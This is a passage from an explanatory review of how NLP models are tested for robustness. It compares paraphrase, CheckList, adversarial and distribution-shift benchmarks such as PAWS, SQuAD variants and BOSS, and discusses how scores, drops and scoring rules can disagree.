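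Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a small model themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained one from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain essentially no typos, and then tested it on stories with added typos. We can be fairly sure that the typos were new to this model. But a large model was probably trained on text with millions of typos, so the small model's failures may not predict how the large one would do.

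## Do the different tests agree on which models are robust?

Someone choosing between two models needs to know whether the one that does better on stress tests will also do better on altered text or text from new sources. Most papers don't show this because they use only one kind of test. The best evidence comes from a few studies that ran many models on the same set of tests. We start with Quora's duplicate questions dataset (QQP) because researchers have tried nearly every kind of test on it.

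### Five tests of duplicate detection

After the usual training, BERT classifies about 90% of ordinary QQP test pairs correctly. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) suspected that such models label any two questions made of the same words as duplicates. Only about 1,000 QQP pairs have identical words, and 80% of those are duplicates. The shortcut therefore fails on about 200 of the 404,351 pairs, too few to affect accuracy noticeably.

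To create more pairs on which the shortcut fails, the researchers scrambled real questions:

1. Label each word or name in a question by type, such as adjective or place.
2. Put words of the same type in each other's positions, using a language model to find the most natural result. "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?"
3. Drop the new question if the language model rates it as much less probable than the original.
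4. Have annotators correct or reject awkward sentences.
5. Ask five annotators whether the two questions mean the same, and keep the pair if at least four agree.

This produced 12,665 Quora pairs, 31% of them duplicates. A larger set from Wikipedia also uses sentences translated into German and back, which usually keep their meaning. Zhang et al. tested six models on 677 of the Quora pairs, before and after adding about 12,000 other PAWS pairs to the models' training data. The table shows each model's accuracy.

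| Model | QQP | PAWS | PAWS, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| Decomposable Attention | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

Before the extra training, PAWS shows that all six models share a weakness but hardly helps to rank them. A model that always answered "duplicate" would score about 31%, and with 677 pairs the standard error is nearly two points. ESIM has the highest accuracy, but its AP of 26.9% is lower than expected from random scores. After the extra training, the models rank in almost the same order on PAWS as on QQP, but the gaps between them are much larger. BERT beats the BiLSTM by 4 points on QQP and by 27 on PAWS.

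CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, covers a wider range of abilities. The tester lists what a model should be able to handle, such as names, negation or the order of events, and writes simple tests for each. There are three types:

- **Minimum functionality tests** consist of easy examples of one ability, like the small checks that programmers write for each part of a program.
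- **Invariance tests** make a change that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typing error.
- **Directional expectation tests** make a change that should affect the answer, such as replacing the city in only one of two matching questions.

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on QQP. All of them scored above 89% on the ordinary test, but accuracy was as low as 51% on CheckList's 53 tests for duplicate detection. Each model scored below 60% on between 15% and 35% of these tests, and on seven tests, no model scored above 60%. The results for each test are more useful than the average because a model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test.

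Evidence about adversarial changes to QQP is thinner. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) used AdvGLUE++, an extension of AdvGLUE whose attacks include word substitutions and misspellings. Llama-2-7B got 48.8% of the altered Quora pairs right, Llama-2-13B 54.0% and Mixtral 8x7B 57.4%. Without scores on the original pairs, we can't tell how much the attacks lowered accuracy. Llama-2-7B also had an F1 of 65.0%. If that is the F1 for duplicates, the model correctly labelled only about 1% of all pairs as non-duplicates, so it probably answered "duplicate" almost every time.

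All-pairs testing gives the lowest figure, but on a different scale.

| Test on Quora questions | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | BERT | 90.5% accuracy |
| PAWS | The same BERT | 33.5% accuracy |
| CheckList | OPT-125M, lowest of 19 | 51% accuracy |
| AdvGLUE++ | Mixtral 8x7B, highest of three | 57.4% accuracy |
| All pairs | BERT, trained on a different split | 2.4% AP |

Only the first two rows share a model and a measure, so we can't tell from the table which test is hardest. But the tests clearly measure different mistakes. PAWS contains non-duplicates that share all their words, while most non-duplicates in an all-pairs test share hardly any. A detector that ignored word order could still do well over all pairs, where scrambled questions are rare. One that understood word order perfectly could still wrongly match questions on unrelated topics, such as rupee notes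 and the distant future.

### One hundred reading models and four sources

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested over 100 systems from the leaderboard of the reading test SQuAD, enough to check whether rankings agree. They built four new test sets, each with about 8,000 to 10,000 questions. The paragraphs came from other Wikipedia articles, the *New York Times*, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They reused SQuAD's instructions and interface for crowdworkers, so the sets differ mainly in their source text.

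They divide the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts:

difference = (effect of reusing the old test) + (effect of the new source) + (sampling error).

The first part was small. Scores on the new Wikipedia questions differed from the original scores by only 1.5 points on average, and the newest models did not lose noticeably more than older ones. The effect could have been larger, because developers had compared their models on the same SQuAD test for years and might have selected those that happened to suit it.

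Average F1 fell by 3.8 points on the newspaper questions, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, but the models stayed in much the same order. A straight line fitted to the old and new scores accounts for 97% of the variation between models on the newspaper questions, 90% on Reddit and 89% on Amazon.

| | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
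| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |

XLNet was the main exception. It ranked first on SQuAD but fifth on Amazon. On the newspaper questions, its F1 score fell by nearly 10 points, compared with about two for BERT. Its exact match score, which counts only answers identical to a reference answer, fell by 40 points, so it must often have found roughly the right words but started or stopped in the wrong place. A closely related system, XLNet-123, did not have this problem, so a model's family does not reliably predict its robustness.

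### How much robustness is left after accuracy?

If old scores predict new ones this well, a separate robustness score may add little. To isolate what it adds, researchers can fit the line and calculate how far each model is above or below it:

effective robustness = new score − (a + b × old score),

where a and b are the intercept and slope of the line. On Amazon, b is 1.36. A model that is one point better on SQuAD is therefore expected to score 1.36 points higher on Amazon, so its fall will be 0.36 points smaller. Ranking models by the size of their fall would largely repeat the SQuAD ranking.

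Even if the line accounts for 89% of the variance in the models' Amazon scores, the rest can still matter. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. Their distances from the line then have a standard deviation of 8 × √0.11, or about 2.7 points, which is far more than the sampling error in one model's score. Some of this scatter comes from fitting a straight line to a slightly curved pattern. When Miller and colleagues used a scale that stretches scores near 100%, the line explained 94% of the variance.

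People scored far above the line on Reddit and Amazon, which shows that the new questions weren't simply unanswerable or badly labelled. Delphi, a system trained on six question-answering datasets, was also far above the line, but many other systems with equally varied training data stayed close to it.

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) conclude that higher accuracy alone does not explain why pretrained models are more robust. They compared 13 models on seven datasets, which they split by restaurant type, product category or news outlet, or paired with a similar dataset. When a test of judging sentence similarity moved from image captions to video captions, an older neural network's score fell by more than 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. Models with similar accuracy on IMDB film reviews also differed considerably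 on SST-2, a set of short reviews by critics.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When models have nearly the same original score, that score can't explain much of the difference between their scores on new text. Miller's models ranged from 77 to 95 on SQuAD in the table above alone, so their original scores could explain far more of the difference. A developer choosing among leading models usually faces nearly tied scores, so tests on new text are most useful for that choice.

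Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise unfamiliar text. They flagged text as unfamiliar when a model's confidence fell below a threshold, which they set to catch 95% of examples from other datasets. When those examples came from online newsgroups, older models also wrongly flagged nearly all ordinary film reviews. Pretrained models did better but were still far from perfect. The same broad group of models was therefore better both at detecting unfamiliar text and at answering correctly on it.

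The tests agree less on whether larger models are more robust. Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller performance drops when moving between the two film datasets, but *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* reports smaller drops for larger fine-tuned models, especially on classification tasks. In Gupta's experiments, larger models generally did better on CheckList, but the gains levelled off, and scores on some individual tests fell by at least 10 points with the next size up.

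### Raw scores and drops can disagree

The choice between the score on new text and the drop from the original can decide which model looks more robust. One reason is that the new text may be harder for any model, including one trained on it. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* separates the two effects. Write A(S→T) for the accuracy of a model trained on source S and tested on target T. Then

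source drop = A(S→S) − A(S→T)

target drop = A(T→T) − A(S→T).

Subtracting one from the other gives

source drop = target drop + [ A(S→S) − A(T→T) ].

The last term measures how much harder the target is than the source when the model for each is trained on that same kind of text. Suppose a model scores 90 on its source and 75 on the target. If training on the target would have produced 80, then 10 points of the 15-point source drop come from the target's extra difficulty, and better training data could recover the other 5. If training on the target would have produced only 70, the model lost nothing by training on the source instead.

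The researchers calculated both drops for more than 14,000 shifts, using 21 models and seven tasks. For fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variation in source drops on natural language inference and 92% to 96% on three text-generation tasks. Some correlation is expected because the difference is one component of the source drop, but a correlation this strong means that the other component varied much less. On sentiment analysis the figure was only 34%, so a large drop can have different causes on different tasks.

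Their results for aspect-based sentiment analysis, which finds opinions about particular features of a product or service, show that the size of a drop in score can be misleading. The best fine-tuned model averaged 74.4% on text from its own training domain and 47.2% on other domains. GPT-4, with four examples in its prompt, scored 51.0% when the examples came from the test domain and 47.9% when they didn't. The fine-tuned model dropped about 27 points and GPT-4 only about 3, but their scores on unfamiliar domains were almost equal. Someone with labelled data from the right domain would do much better with the fine-tuned model, despite its larger drop.

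Target drops can mislead too. On PAWS, the bag-of-words model lost 54 points from its QQP score and BERT lost 57. Training on PAWS added one point for the bag of words and over 51 for BERT. By that comparison, the bag of words has almost no target drop, but only because it can't use word order and fails whatever it trains on. (The models trained on QQP and PAWS together, so this only approximates the definition.)

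This also leaves some doubt about the Amazon result. People lost only three points, but questions that are easy for people could still be harder for models. Training the same systems on Amazon questions would show how much of the 17-point loss came from training on Wikipedia.

### The choice of new data

Even tests of the same kind can support opposite conclusions. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, trained T5-large, a language model, to classify Amazon reviews as positive, neutral or negative. It scored 90.9% on Amazon and did about as well or better on three other review datasets, but much worse elsewhere:

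| Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DSC, product reviews | 95.6% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 92.7% |
| Yelp, business reviews | 89.3% |
| SST, short film reviews | 75.2% |
| SemEval, tweets | 49.9% |
| DynaSent, partly adversarial sentences | 47.4% |

Testing only on IMDB would make the model look robust, while testing on tweets would make it look fragile. The easy datasets, DSC and IMDB, also have no reviews labeled neutral, so the model can't lose points there by mistaking neutral text for positive or negative.

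Yuan and colleagues designed the BOSS benchmark to remain difficult. For each of five tasks, they chose a large and varied training dataset and three test datasets from other sources. They used embeddings to avoid datasets that resembled the training data too closely, then favoured those on which a trained model lost the most accuracy. BOSS therefore leaves room to measure progress, but its average drop can't be used to estimate how much accuracy models lose under a typical change of source. Selecting for large drops also favours datasets that are hard regardless of the change of source.

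BOSS varied model size, training time, the amount of training data and the number of trainable parameters, and found no single relationship between scores on the original test data and scores on new data. In most tasks, new scores rose steadily with original scores, but by less than a point for each point gained, so better models had larger drops. On Reddit and Amazon, better models had smaller drops. In question answering, new scores rose slowly at first and faster once models did well on SQuAD. Leaderboard models had probably already reached the scores where this faster rise occurs, which could explain why the drops Miller measured shrank as accuracy improved. On some inference datasets, new scores fell before they rose. The researchers suspect that models learned shortcuts such as word overlap before they learned the task.

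Some published tests may no longer distinguish between good models. Gupta and colleagues collected 101 combinations of training and test data from conference papers of 2020 to 2022. In 14 of them, at least one fine-tuned model scored above 90% on the original test and lost no more than three points on the new one. The best score was 97.9% on the one-word changes by Glockner and colleagues, but only 49.6% on ANLI's third round and 50.9% on PAWS. These scores may belong to different models, but they show that a high score on one inference test is little evidence of a high score on another.

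The ranking of different kinds of model also changes with the test. In BOSS, a fine-tuned model beat GPT-3.5, which had examples in its prompt, by 90.9% to 87.8% on Amazon reviews, but lost by 47.4% to 77.2% on DynaSent. On natural language inference, GPT-3.5 was better on ANLI and worse on WANLI, although both are difficult sets outside the fine-tuned model's training data. Yuan and colleagues caution that GPT-3.5 may have seen some of the supposedly new datasets in training.

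### When the scoring rule changes the verdict

Adversarial tests can disagree even about the same model and attack. The usual attack success rate counts every error that an attack causes. Gupta and colleagues propose counting an error only if the correct answer stays the same and a separate detector fails to recognise the text as altered.

The detector was trained on texts made by TextFooler, an attack that replaces words. TextFooler succeeded against GPT2-XL on 94.9% of MNLI examples under the old rule and 6% under the new one. The detector had not been trained on DeepWordBug, an attack that changes letters, but that attack's success rate on MNLI still fell by an average of 51.5 percentage points across the 19 models.

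These falls come from correcting the answers and then removing texts the detector caught. For three of the five attacks, about 40% of the altered MNLI examples no longer had their original answer, so many apparent errors weren't errors. The detector then caught many of the remaining texts. Correcting the answers improves the measurement, but adding the detector means the result describes a model with a filter rather than the model alone. The attacks also did not try to evade the detector, as a determined spammer would, so 6% may be too optimistic. GPT-4 supplied the corrected answers on samples of 100 examples per dataset, with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%. These uncertainties are much smaller than the fall from 94.9%, but they matter when comparing models with similar attack success rates.

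### Can one kind of robustness come at the expense of another?

Researchers have extensively studied the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classifiers, where training against tiny pixel changes often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Findings about images don't always carry over to language. Hendrycks and colleagues note that larger image models lose less performance on new data than smaller ones do, but they didn't find this in the language models they tested.

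For text, the clearest drawback of training for robustness is lower accuracy on unaltered examples, which fell eight points with Jia's certified training. Such a drop isn't inevitable, since BERT's accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5% after it trained on PAWS. Both results measure accuracy on ordinary examples, so neither compares two kinds of robustness.

BOSS includes a more direct comparison. FreeLB, a training method that makes small adversarial changes to the numbers representing words, had these effects on a detector of toxic comments:

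| Test data | Ordinary training | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (original source) | 87.2% | 85.6% |
| AdvCivil (adversarially altered comments) | 57.5% | 63.6% |
| Implicit Hate (tweets) | 63.8% | 62.2% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written text) | 68.8% | 68.0% |

This change could largely reflect a greater readiness to call comments toxic, rather than a trade of performance on natural text for resistance to attacks. Without fine-tuning, the language model T0-3B scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, with examples in its prompt, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. The two models' scores add up to about 100% on each dataset, as they would if T0 called nearly everything toxic and LLaMA nearly nothing. In that case, about 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil are toxic, and any model that starts answering "toxic" more often will tend to score lower on Civil Comments and higher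 on AdvCivil.

The same difference in positive rate might explain why classifiers that improved on Civil Comments got worse on AdvCivil in the BOSS experiments. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that the better classifiers relied more on misleading clues, which the attacks removed. Separate error rates for toxic and harmless comments would help decide between the explanations. Another reason the gain from FreeLB is uncertain is that, elsewhere in the paper, the score for ordinary training on AdvCivil is 50.7% instead of 57.5%, a difference larger than the gain.

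Another apparent trade-off may come from a preference for one label. EDA, which randomly edits words in the training examples, lowered accuracy on MNLI from 89.4% to 65.6% but raised it from 37.1% to 46.3% on ContractNLI, a set of legal inference problems. Two untrained models scored exactly 46.29% on ContractNLI, which suggests that a model could get that score by always giving the same answer. The model trained with EDA may have come close to doing so.

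Yang and colleagues looked for a general relationship in large language models. They tried two ways of cleaning up a model's input. One, AHP, asks the model to find and remove suspicious text, and the other, ICR, asks it to rewrite the input to resemble given examples. They then compared accuracy on adversarial tests with accuracy on product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart and on medical cases, which they assumed to be unlike the models' training data. They found no clear relationship for Llama-2-7B, a negative one for Llama-2-13B and a positive one for Mixtral. Part of their data shows where the signs come from:

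| Model and method | PromptRobust (adversarial) | Flipkart reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, unaided | 77.4% | 75.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, AHP | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| Llama-2-13B, ICR | 80.9% | 75.2% |
| Mixtral, unaided | 80.2% | 80.7% |
| Mixtral, AHP | 85.5% | 84.7% |
| Mixtral, ICR | 69.2% | 85.0% |

The negative result for Llama-2-13B is largely due to AHP, which lowered the model's accuracy on the adversarial test. AHP is meant to protect models against attacks and failed to do so here, so the result isn't evidence that resisting attacks makes a model worse on new text. Even for Mixtral, ICR hurt performance on one test and improved it on the other.

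Each pair of tests also provides only three or four data points per model. Even when two sets of three normally distributed scores are unrelated, their correlation is above 0.7 or below -0.7 about half the time. Combining several pairs of tests adds data points, but they reuse the same scores. The Flipkart sample has only 300 reviews, so each accuracy there has a standard error of over two percentage points. The researchers call the conclusion uncertain and recommend more models and benchmarks. A convincing study would need dozens of models, as Miller's had, each measured on original accuracy and both kinds of test.
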